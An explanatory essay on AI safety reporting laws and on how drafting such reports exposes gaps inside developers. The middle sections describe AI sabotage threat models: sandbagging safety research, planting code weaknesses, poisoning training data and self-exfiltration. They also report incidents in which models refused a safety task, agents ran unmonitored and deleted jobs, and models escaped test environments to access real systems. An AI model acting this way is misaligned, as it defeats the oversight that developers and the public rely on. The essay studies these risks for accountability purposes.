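# How writing an AI safety report changes the company that writes it

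## What an AI safety report is and how writing one could change its author

An AI safety report is a document in which an AI developer describes the serious risks of its models, the evidence on those risks and the safeguards in place. Developers began publishing these reports voluntarily, usually alongside a new model. California and the European Union now require them in some form, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that will require them. The laws place the heaviest duties on frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

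The usual argument for AI safety reports is that regulators, researchers and customers learn something only the company knew, and that the company behaves better because they are watching. Another argument, which gets less attention, is that compiling the report changes the company before anyone outside reads it. An employee who has to write down how a safeguard works must first find out, and sometimes discovers that it doesn't work. Researchers have little direct evidence from AI companies about how often this happens or under what conditions, so much of what they know comes from older kinds of compulsory reporting.

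### The main kinds of report

The most familiar kind of AI safety report is the **system card**, also called a model card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, behaviour and safeguards. It began as an industry custom, and developers still decide most of what goes into it.

A **transparency report** is a document that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires from frontier developers. A smaller developer's report need only give the company's web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, none of which concerns danger. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. The law defines catastrophic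 risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage, because a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A developer may use its system card as the transparency report if the card includes all the required information, so a company that already wrote thorough system cards may need to add only a few paragraphs.

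The European **Model Report** is more demanding. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025), a developer that has signed the Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, before placing a model on the market. The report describes the model and how the developer intends it to behave. It must also include a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to go ahead. That account is hard to write if nobody clearly decided to release the model.

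Anthropic invented the **Risk Report** and introduced it in February 2026. According to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it shares much of its content with a system card but appears every three to six months rather than with each release. It covers all the company's public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. It must give an overall judgement of the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

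Finally, a **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers used safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms long before anyone proposed them for AI. A system card can simply list test results, but a safety case has to connect them to a conclusion, which exposes any gaps between them. None of the American state laws requires a safety case, and the Code's "reasons for proceeding" are the closest thing to one.

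### Anthropic's policy, version 3

The Risk Report was introduced as part of a larger and more contentious change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which dates from September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the earlier versions as a series of capability levels, each with its own required safeguards, and a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause and turned some of the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. The company argues that if one developer stops while the rest continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

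In return, Anthropic offered mostly documents: the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which the company grades itself. It kept its existing protections in place. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee accountable for carrying out the policy, and a channel through which staff can report breaches anonymously.

Williams and Freund came round to a fairly favourable view of the exchange, and one reason they relay matters for any safety report. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher level would have triggered very costly work or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Removing those automatic consequences makes it easier for the company to be candid, but also means that a candid report obliges it to do less. The loss of the pause commitment particularly troubled them at first, and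 they also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 2026, outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past a very high threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests a review.

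Anthropic calls the Roadmap a "forcing function", meaning a requirement that makes people do something they would otherwise postpone. It is referring to work that several departments must share and that competes with commercial priorities. Anthropic also counts this forcing effect among the past successes of its policy. This is the company's own assessment, and it concerns public goals that are graded, which motivate action more strongly than a description of the current situation does.

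### Who must write what in December 2026

New York's law is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois became the third state to legislate in July, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). All three laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

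| Law | Status | Who must write | What they must write | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California Legislature) | In force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | A safety framework; a transparency report for each new model; regular summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | The public; the state Office of Emergency Services for the internal-use summaries |
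| RAISE Act (New York State Senate) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois General Assembly) | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly report by an independent auditor | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General for the audit |
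| EU AI Act and its Code (European Commission) | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Under the Code, a Model Report | The AI Office |

The American laws require a large developer to write a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft, governs all this internally and handles the risks of using its own models before release. The transparency report records what the company did under that framework for one model. New York's wording is slightly tougher than California's, since it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California asks how the company "approaches" it. The New York office can also add reporting requirements by regulation.

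Illinois goes further with its audit than California and New York, which ask only for a description of how the developer uses third parties, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that both states considered compulsory outside evaluation but removed it before the final text. The Illinois auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior people with the power to carry out the rules. Oddly, the Act sets no separate start date for transparency reports, yet the risk summaries in them refer to a framework that nobody has to publish until 2028.

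In Europe, the Act legally requires providers of the most advanced models to mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents and keep their models secure, according to CSET's summary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show that it complies by following the Code, which is optional, or in some other way. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. CSIS found that the European rules also cover more models than the American ones and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

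One company may therefore have to write several documents about much the same facts. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for its statutory duties, and Williams and Freund judge that the content of its Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what California's internal-use summaries and the EU's reports call for. The first document probably requires most of the investigative work, and the later ones may be largely copied and trimmed from it.

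### From a duty to report to a changed decision

None of these laws is presented as a way to reform the company that writes the report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, public bodies gain the means to verify companies' claims, and policymakers get better evidence for later rules. The California Legislature said it intended to create more transparency, and added that safety would still depend in part on developers taking due care. Any improvement from drafting the report is a by-product, and it requires a good deal to go right inside the company.

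A company that has to write a safety report must first collect facts. A signatory of the EU Code has to test its model, work out how harm could occur, estimate how likely and how severe it would be, and describe the results. The drafter needs material from teams that may never have had to explain their work to each other.

Somebody has to vouch for each fact in a safety report, so the company has to decide who. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Illinois auditors will look for empowered senior staff. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has headings for defining responsibilities and allocating resources. Naming someone senior is only a start, because the company still has to decide who looks at a particular alarm on a Sunday night.

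The team then drafts the report, which means turning loose beliefs into statements that can be wrong. "We're fairly comfortable with this" has to become a claim with a reason. The Code's requirement to state the conditions under which a justification would fail is especially useful here, because a team that cannot name any such condition probably does not understand its own argument.

At Anthropic, subject experts write the Risk Report, and colleagues who did not write it look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and this criticism, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust then receive the decision, the report and the criticism. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other companies' models, the board and the Trust must also approve it. Passing the criticism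 upwards matters a great deal, because an executive who sees only a polished text can't know what the drafters argued about.

Finally, later decisions have to take account of the report, and this step is the easiest to neglect. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or to track and report noteworthy departures, which the next report has to discuss. It also gives the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, so a manager who later wants to loosen a safeguard is arguing against something colleagues have already read.

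Suppose, for example, that a developer has a filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens. The engineer who built it a year ago has moved to another team. An employee drafting the safety report for the next model writes "we monitor the filter continuously" and asks who does the monitoring. Nobody knows. The employee finds that the alerts go to a mailbox no one opens, and that nobody ever connected the filter to the version of the product that business customers use. The company assigns the filter to a named team, connects it to that version, repeats the tests and delays the release by four days. By the time the company publishes the report, its one sentence about continuous monitoring is true.

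A different drafter, with the text due that evening, would have left the sentence in without asking anyone, and the published report would have been identical.

### Writing effect, publication effect and self-selection

Repairing the filter is an example of a **writing effect**, a change inside an organisation that comes from compiling the report, whether or not any outsider reads it. A **publication effect** is a change that comes from how outsiders react to the report, or from how the company expects them to react. If most of the benefit comes from writing, a confidential report would do nearly as well as a public one, and heavy redaction would remove little of that benefit. If most of it comes from publication, a report that no outsider reads is almost a waste of effort.

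The two are hard to separate because drafters already have expected readers in mind as they work. The employee in the example may have looked for a name out of professional habit, in which case writing the report would have had the same effect even if nobody had ever read it. Or the employee may have looked because a regulator might ask, or because the company's lawyers worry about false statements. In that case the prospect of readers caused the repair, although it happened during drafting, long before publication.

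California has accidentally created something close to a test of whether writing about risks changes a company without public pressure. AI companies send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts those summaries from the public records law. Customers and journalists can't react to them, so public embarrassment doesn't explain any changes that follow from compiling them. Fear of regulators still might, because officials receive the summaries and a company may fear an official more than a newspaper.

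Comparing companies with one another has a different problem, which is self-selection. A carefully managed company will probably write a fuller report than a careless one, and its models would probably be safer even if it wrote no report. Good reports and good safety would then go together without either causing the other. Self-selection is common in AI. Companies choose whether to sign the EU Code. Anthropic chose to write Risk Reports, and Williams and Freund found no other frontier company that explains its decisions to proceed in a structured way. If Anthropic turns out to have fewer accidents than its rivals, the Risk Reports might be a cause, or whatever made the company want to write them might also have made it safer.

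Requiring reports by law only partly helps with this, because companies can still choose how much effort to put into them. These laws also followed existing practice. The California Legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry norm, and CSIS observes that the bills that passed were the modest ones that mirror what companies were already doing. A study of the leading developers before and after January 2026 might find little change simply because the law required little that was new to them.

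The $500 million line would in principle allow a cleaner comparison, since a frontier developer just above it must summarise its risk assessments and one just below it need not, but there are too few companies to compare. Williams and Freund count a dozen that have adopted a safety framework at all. The most persuasive evidence would be a company's own dated drafts and repair logs, showing that someone raised a question in the margin before the problem was fixed. Outsiders seldom see such records. They mostly get testimony from current and former employees, who were in a position to know but often have a stake in the answer.

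### Three older kinds of reporting

Other compulsory reports have run for decades and across thousands of organisations, which gives researchers the numbers that AI lacks.

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers of listed companies to assess and report on their companies' internal controls, the routine checks meant to prevent or catch errors, such as having a second person approve a payment. These companies examine their own safeguards, as an AI developer does when it writes a safety report. However, accountants have settled standards for a correct figure, and many errors come to light later when companies correct their accounts, while AI developers have no agreed measure of acceptable risk.

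An impact assessment is a written analysis of a project's likely harms that its sponsor or a public agency makes before the project goes ahead. Similarly, a developer writes a Model Report before putting a model on the market. But the project is usually fairly definite, such as a road or a patient database, whereas a developer keeps changing a model after release and discovers some of its abilities only from use.

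Pollution and carbon reporting requires companies to work out and disclose what they emit. Like the first tests of a new model, this can produce a figure that nobody had before. But a company can weigh or estimate the solvent it emits and compare the amount with last year's, while most of the catastrophes in AI safety reports have never happened.

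## Collecting the evidence: how compiling a report exposes gaps

The drafter of an AI safety report has no record of past catastrophes to count, so they have to work out how one could happen and then find out what in the company would stop it. A detailed public account describes how people did this for a report on sabotage by AI models, which Anthropic published in October 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4 as the main example.

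Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice. Once a model became good enough at AI research, the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force would require Anthropic to write a complete argument that the risk from models with harmful goals was acceptable. Opus 4 was not that good, so nothing in the policy depended on the report's conclusion. The team wanted to learn what was hard about writing such an argument, try out a way of reviewing it, and find gaps in Anthropic's existing protections.

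"Sabotage" here means harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. If a person uses a model to make a weapon, that is misuse, and Anthropic assesses it separately.

### Nine pathways and hundreds of people

In his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman (2025), the report's first author, explained that the team had planned a different sort of document. It was to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it had no goals that would lead it to try, and that the company would catch it if it did try.

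None of the three quite worked. The argument from incapacity was weak because, Bowman said, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody is monitoring them. The argument about goals came closest. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden hostile aims, but the team could not rule out that something unusual in a single conversation would disrupt a model's normal behaviour and give it a chance to do damage. Bowman also thought that neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to catch sabotage, and that there were still awkward trade-offs with privacy and response time. Anthropic researchers had written about this three-part approach before, but its weaknesses became much harder to ignore when they tried to complete it for a model that customers were using.

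So the team started from specific ways things could go wrong. Anthropic (2025) lists nine "pathways", most of which are important early steps towards a disaster rather than the disaster itself. Four concern the company's research and code: a model might do deliberately poor work on safety research in general, sabotage particular safety projects, hide weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or corrupt the data used to train later models. A model might also leak company secrets to damage its developer, copy itself to computers outside the company's control, or keep running inside the company without permission. The last two are sabotage inside another AI developer and sabotage inside a major government.

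For each of the nine pathways, the authors had to state how much reassurance they drew from four sources: the limits of the model's abilities, the evidence about its goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to trouble, and anything specific to that pathway. This makes a grid of thirty-six boxes, so a drafter who has nothing to put in a box can see the gap. A general assurance that "we monitor our models" is not enough to fill the grid.

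Bowman said the team spent most of the last several months gathering information on what the company could detect. For each scenario, they asked who would see the strange behaviour, whom that person would tell, which automated systems would raise an alarm, who would receive it and how quickly they would respond. They talked to hundreds of people to find out.

The team also kept revising the list of pathways until it felt reasonably confident that ruling out these nine would rule out the risk of sabotage more broadly. The rest of the argument depends on that judgement.

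After about six months, the team had a document of roughly sixty pages, built from a few dozen small claims. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The evidence was most reassuring about sabotage that would require long, reliable and well-hidden work, because Opus 4 often made obvious mistakes on tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. It was less reassuring about single damaging acts. The team was least able to rule out a deliberate leak of the company's secrets, although they considered that pathway the furthest from a catastrophe. They did not think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on a numerical probability.

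### What the pilot turned up

Bowman's most concrete example is a problem with file permissions, the settings that determine who may read or change a file. Nobody had been tracking the problem, and it turned out to be important to the argument about two or three of the pathways. The team also realised that an interpretability method, a technique for examining what happens inside a model, could make part of the argument much stronger, though the company had not been prioritising it.

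A security audit could have found the same permissions problem and ranked it low among many minor faults. By writing out the pathways, the team learned that several parts of its safety argument depended on those permissions, which is a good reason to deal with the problem sooner. The example is good evidence that drafting exposed a gap, but Bowman said only that the company should intervene, not whether it had.

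There is better evidence of a change in training. Much of the case for Opus 4 relied on the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, since a model that plans sabotage in plain words is fairly easy to catch. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic's own training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. By the time the report came out, the company had moved away from this kind of training in two newer models, partly so that it could trust their written reasoning more. The report says that drafting and review "supported" changes of this kind. That modest wording is appropriate, because Anthropic had other reasons to want readable reasoning and might have changed its training anyway.

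The change was hard to complete. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's later admission that it had accidentally let models' reasoning influence their rewards in several training runs. Anthropic estimated that this affected 5.1 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent for two later models. It had previously believed it had removed almost every source of the problem. A team can therefore document a real weakness, try to fix it, and still have it a year later.

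Bowman's group had spent more than two years on safety cases about misaligned models before the pilot, and had written roughly two detailed ones for hypothetical future models. Working on a real deployment changed its focus "quite dramatically", he said, because the team had to establish exactly what security and interpretability evidence the company had at that moment. A team writing a hypothetical case can assume that the company logs all access to its computers, but for a real one it has to ask the people who run them, and may learn that some access isn't logged. A safety report is therefore more likely to expose problems if it describes current models and safeguards. Planning for a future model lets the drafter skip most of the awkward questions.

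### The report on weapons safeguards

Holden Karnofsky, another of the pilot's four named authors, gave a similar account of an earlier document. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), including filters meant to stop people from using its models to develop chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky worked on the safeguards report, which Anthropic wrote to explain to its board and the public why it believed these protections met its own standard.

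In February 2026 Karnofsky recalled that just writing the report had required the team to gather information from many sources in one place. Afterwards the team felt much better able to see its biggest weaknesses and which parts of its argument mattered most.

That information was scattered because the work was spread across departments with different priorities. By Karnofsky's account, someone had to build the filters into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap enough to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. Someone also had to make sure that partner companies offering Anthropic's models on their own platforms ran the same filters. Few of the people doing these jobs would have needed to know how all the others were getting on.

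Karnofsky gave no example of a weakness that the team found or fixed because of this report. He was specific about the benefits of the Responsible Scaling Policy itself, and believed that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very much like it. But that was the effect of a public target, backed by the company's leadership and an officer who met regularly with the departments involved. Most of the work on the filters had to be done before a report could assess how well they met the standard. Writing the report probably helped the team understand what it had built and what remained to be done, but contributed little to the building itself.

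Neither Bowman nor Karnofsky is an independent source. Both worked for the company that published the documents they were describing, and both had helped to write them. Karnofsky had also led the rewriting of the policy that made Risk Reports a regular duty. They may well be right that writing taught them a lot, but people who have spent half a year on a sixty-page document tend to believe it was worth the effort. Nobody has published a comparison with what a good security review would have found in the same six months.

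### When the company changes the rule instead

Some gaps are mundane failures to follow a policy. In October 2024, a year after adopting its policy, Anthropic checked what it had done against what it had promised and published four shortcomings, which it lists in the policy's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed a round of tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests without changing the policy's text, although the policy could be read as requiring that change. Some tests might have underestimated a model's abilities because they left out basic ways of improving its performance, such as letting it make several attempts or reason step by step. One group of tests was not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy described.

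The company judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay. It responded to the weak testing methods by changing its work, and began tracking them systematically. In the other three cases, it mainly changed the policy by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, clarifying the ambiguous wording about placeholder tests, and noting that its techniques could not yet confidently predict the safety margin.

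Some of these revisions were sensible, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one. But when a drafter finds that practice doesn't match the text, the company can always edit the text instead of changing the practice. A count of "gaps closed" after a safety report would treat the two as equal.

### A safeguard that was not running

Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, opens by describing itself as "a risk assessment of Anthropic's activities as a whole". It rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use Anthropic's models to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections behind that rating included real-time filters and manual vetting of users whom Anthropic had exempted from them.

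To help train its models, Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with them and judge their answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the filters were off for all traffic on the contractors' platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with those protections, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and some vendors' screening was quite inadequate.

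Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report of August 2026. It acknowledged that the February report had not considered these platforms as a place where risk could arise, and corrected its assessment of the weapons risk at that time from very low to low. Anthropic then used an AI model to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

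The correction is easy to confuse with another change in the same document. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, also from very low to low, because of recent cybersecurity incidents. That was a new judgement about current risk, while the weapons correction meant the earlier assessment had been too favourable when published.

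Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz explains how Anthropic found the missing filters, so there are no grounds for crediting the discovery to the writing of a report. Someone may have noticed while preparing the next Risk Report, or an engineer may have come across the problem during unrelated work. Also in April, an outside tip led the company to a separate incident in which a few contractors had gained unauthorized access to models. Investigating one problem may have revealed the other, though neither account says so.

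The gap shows that a company can miss a serious problem more than once while writing about its safeguards. The filters were off for contractors from the month the ASL-3 protections began, so the gap was there from the start of the arrangements that Karnofsky's team was documenting. The team came to understand its weaknesses better, but the filters were still off when Anthropic wrote the February report, which covered the same filters again.

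The February drafters were thorough about models, including those that no customer could use, but a list of models doesn't show every place where someone can use them. A team can test a filter for months, pay outsiders to break it and report the results accurately without learning that it is switched off somewhere nobody thought to include. Karnofsky's list of tasks included checking commercial partners' platforms, which is very close to the right question. Asking who else had access, and how, might have exposed the problem.

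The usual records would not have helped much either. The setting that switched off the filters for contractors also prevented the company from recording their suspicious conversations for review, so a drafter checking those records would have found no signs of trouble, which would have looked like good news. To discover the gap, somebody would have had to notice that a whole category of traffic was missing, which is hard without a separate list of what should be there.

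Some omissions are deliberate and reasonable. The pilot stated that it concentrated on the use of models inside Anthropic and major governments. The February report kept eight of the pilot's nine pathways and dropped deliberate leaks from the main list, probably because they seemed so far from a catastrophe, although the pilot had been least able to rule them out. Readers can see and dispute choices like these, and the next drafter can reverse them. Nobody had consciously decided to exclude the contractor platforms, so nobody could dispute that exclusion.

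Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about its own knowledge, saying that finding the gap made it think other similar problems were more likely to exist. This reaction is sensible, and it suggests a weakness in ratings such as "very low", which depend on where the company thought to look as well as on what it found there.

### Problems that came to light in other ways

The August report described several other failures, and Mowshowitz recounts how some of them surfaced. Anthropic learned that a model had been refusing part of a safety research task when someone manually reviewed its work three days later. AI agents were running unmonitored on computers with access to sensitive resources, which came to light because one of them accidentally deleted other people's jobs. Staff investigating odd behaviour in a recent model discovered that the filters meant to remove examples of deceptive behaviour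 from training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models, so Anthropic had repeatedly trained models on those examples.

In all three cases, ordinary work or an accident revealed the problem, and the company then described it in the report. Doing so was still useful, because somebody had to establish what happened and decide whether it affected the company's overall assessment, and colleagues in other departments could read the result. But a long list of admitted failures doesn't prove that drafting uncovered them, since a company with good incident records and honest authors could write the same list without discovering anything new.

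In the clearest case of a discovery that did not come from a company's own report, Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were supposed to be isolated, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began investigating after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

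A company-wide security effort had already missed the problem. In April, Anthropic's security team had begun directing an effort to strengthen defences across the company. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its usual job. Most teams had met them by early summer. The company later acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

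This search was expensive and had far more staff than any report is likely to get, but it missed the same sort of problem as the February report. In both cases the problem was on systems where outsiders did part of the work, contractors in one case and evaluation companies in the other. Bowman's team talked to hundreds of people, but asked mainly about how Anthropic would notice and respond. A drafter who works through the company's departments one by one can easily miss a supplier, since each department may assume another is responsible for it.

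It is harder to say whether the Risk Reports themselves should have caught the intrusions. The August report covered events up to July 15 and appeared a month later, so work on it had presumably started by the time the investigation began. That work might eventually have uncovered the incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered what period, models and kinds of evaluation its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. If some of the intrusions happened before February, the first Risk Report missed them as well.

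Anthropic discovered the incidents in July after reading about another company's failure and checking whether it had the same problem. It was neither compiling its own report nor responding to what outsiders thought of one, so the discovery doesn't fit neatly into either a writing effect or a publication effect. Another company's disclosure can help with gaps that internal drafting tends to miss, because that company has already found a place worth looking. A confidential report would be much less useful for this, unless the regulator who received it passed on the warning.

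It is hard to judge from one developer how often this happens, or how often drafting uncovers problems at other companies. In October 2025 Bowman and colleagues knew of no other frontier developer that had written a complete argument like theirs. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards. Almost everything known about the drafting therefore comes from a company that chose to write unusually detailed reports, and Williams and Freund point out that these still rely largely on self-reporting. The admissions of failure are easier to believe than the praise, since Anthropic had little to gain by inventing them. It says it publishes them partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

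## Naming who is responsible: signatures, certifications and assigned roles

People can know about a gap without anyone being responsible for closing it. Suppose ten people at an AI company know that nobody reads the alerts from a filter. All ten may worry about it but expect someone else to act. Then an employee drafting the safety report writes that the safeguards team reviews every alert within a day, and asks the head of that team to confirm the sentence. The head has to arrange the reviews or object to the wording. If the reviews stop six months later, colleagues know to ask the head of the team.

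Making a named person responsible only works if that person has the staff and authority to do the job. A manager who can't hire reviewers or delay a product will just be blamed when something goes wrong.

Financial reporting offers long experience of this, because American law has required two executives to sign each company's reports since 2002.

### What the chief executive and finance chief certify

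Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, now in the U.S. Code (2010), applies to every annual and quarterly report of a listed company. The chief executive and finance chief certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that to their knowledge the accounts fairly present the company's condition. ("Material" roughly means important enough to matter to an investor.)

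They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls. They certify that they designed those controls so that other people in the company bring them important information, particularly while the report is being prepared, and that they evaluated the controls in the previous 90 days. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious deficiencies, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

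The words "to their knowledge" qualify the statements about accuracy but not the ones about controls. An executive who has heard of no errors can honestly say so, but can't honestly certify a system for reporting problems to executives unless one exists. The company has to build that system before the executive signs, so this part of section 302 can change a company before any investor reads the report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued rules to the same effect within a month, and Ropes & Gray (2002) told clients that these also required companies to maintain and evaluate their disclosure procedures.

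Section 906 adds criminal penalties. It requires the same two executives to attach a written statement that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the violation is willful, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years. Both offences require knowledge, so an executive deceived by subordinates commits neither.

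### The chain of signatures underneath

No chief executive of a large company can check its accounts alone, so companies have managers sign statements about the parts of the report they supplied, a practice called **sub-certification**. A division's controller might vouch for that division's sales, and the head of tax for the tax bill. The chief executive relies on both statements when signing for the whole report.

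Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require sub-certification, but the practice spread quickly. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) describes a survey of 555 corporate finance officials taken about a year after the Act. Over two-thirds, including officials at private companies, had to certify information they provided. Morrison's *Benchmarking* (2018) reports a later survey of about 100 companies, most of which collected signatures from division presidents, controllers, tax and treasury staff and the general counsel. Nearly a fifth had more than 50 people sign for each report.

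Sub-certification is now close to universal among large listed companies, though many run it in a way that probably weakens it. EY's *How sub-certification can strengthen disclosure governance* draws on a 2026 survey of 102 public companies, and *Sub-Certifications Are a Common Practice with Significant Variation* (Ervine, 2026) gives the figures. Ninety-two percent of the companies used sub-certifications every quarter, but 68 percent of those users gave everyone the same form, whatever their job or rank. A head of tax and a division president who sign the same form learn little from it about what each should check. Most companies also sent the forms out after the quarter had ended, sometimes when the books were almost closed. EY explains that people can then consider the whole period. This timing is reasonable for catching errors, but it is too late to change how anyone worked during the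 quarter.

Even when a manager writes a real concern on the form, the people editing the report may never see it. Ervine reports that 44 percent kept sub-certification separate from the committee that reviews the company's disclosures. EY recommends linking the two more closely, but it surveyed how companies run the process and did not test whether the process catches errors.

Lawyers also warned early on, in FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, that if enough junior employees sign, responsibility may rest with someone other than the chief executive, or nobody may know who holds it. *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015) tested a related worry by experiment. Participants considered a case in which an employee knows that a superior has committed fraud. When the superior had signed a sub-certification that there was no fraud, participants felt less personally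 responsible for reporting it, and were less inclined to do so, than when the superior had not signed one. The weaker sense of responsibility accounted for part of the drop in willingness to report.

Lowe and colleagues measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation, which may differ from what they would do at work. Still, the result is a reason to worry about collecting signatures for an AI company's safety report. An engineer who knows that a filter is off might stay quiet after seeing that the head of the department has already signed for it.

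### Evidence from share prices and dismissals

The best-known research on whether signing matters is about an SEC order issued on June 27, 2002, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law. The SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 5:30 p.m. on August 14. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no unusual movements in share prices when companies certified, or around August 15 for companies that had failed to. Haslem's explanation, quoted in a university news article, was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Yeager, 2007, *FSU researcher*).

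Other researchers read the same episode differently. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that shares in certifying companies rose more than the market's movements would predict. The gains were associated with reasons to doubt a company's accounts, such as an investigation, aggressive accounting or having used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. The New York Fed paper *Stock market reaction to financial statement certification by bank holding company CEOs* found an average gain of 0.3 to 0.6 percent on certification day for the 42 banking groups under the order. Most of that gain came from groups that certified before the deadline, which may simply have been the ones most confident in their books.

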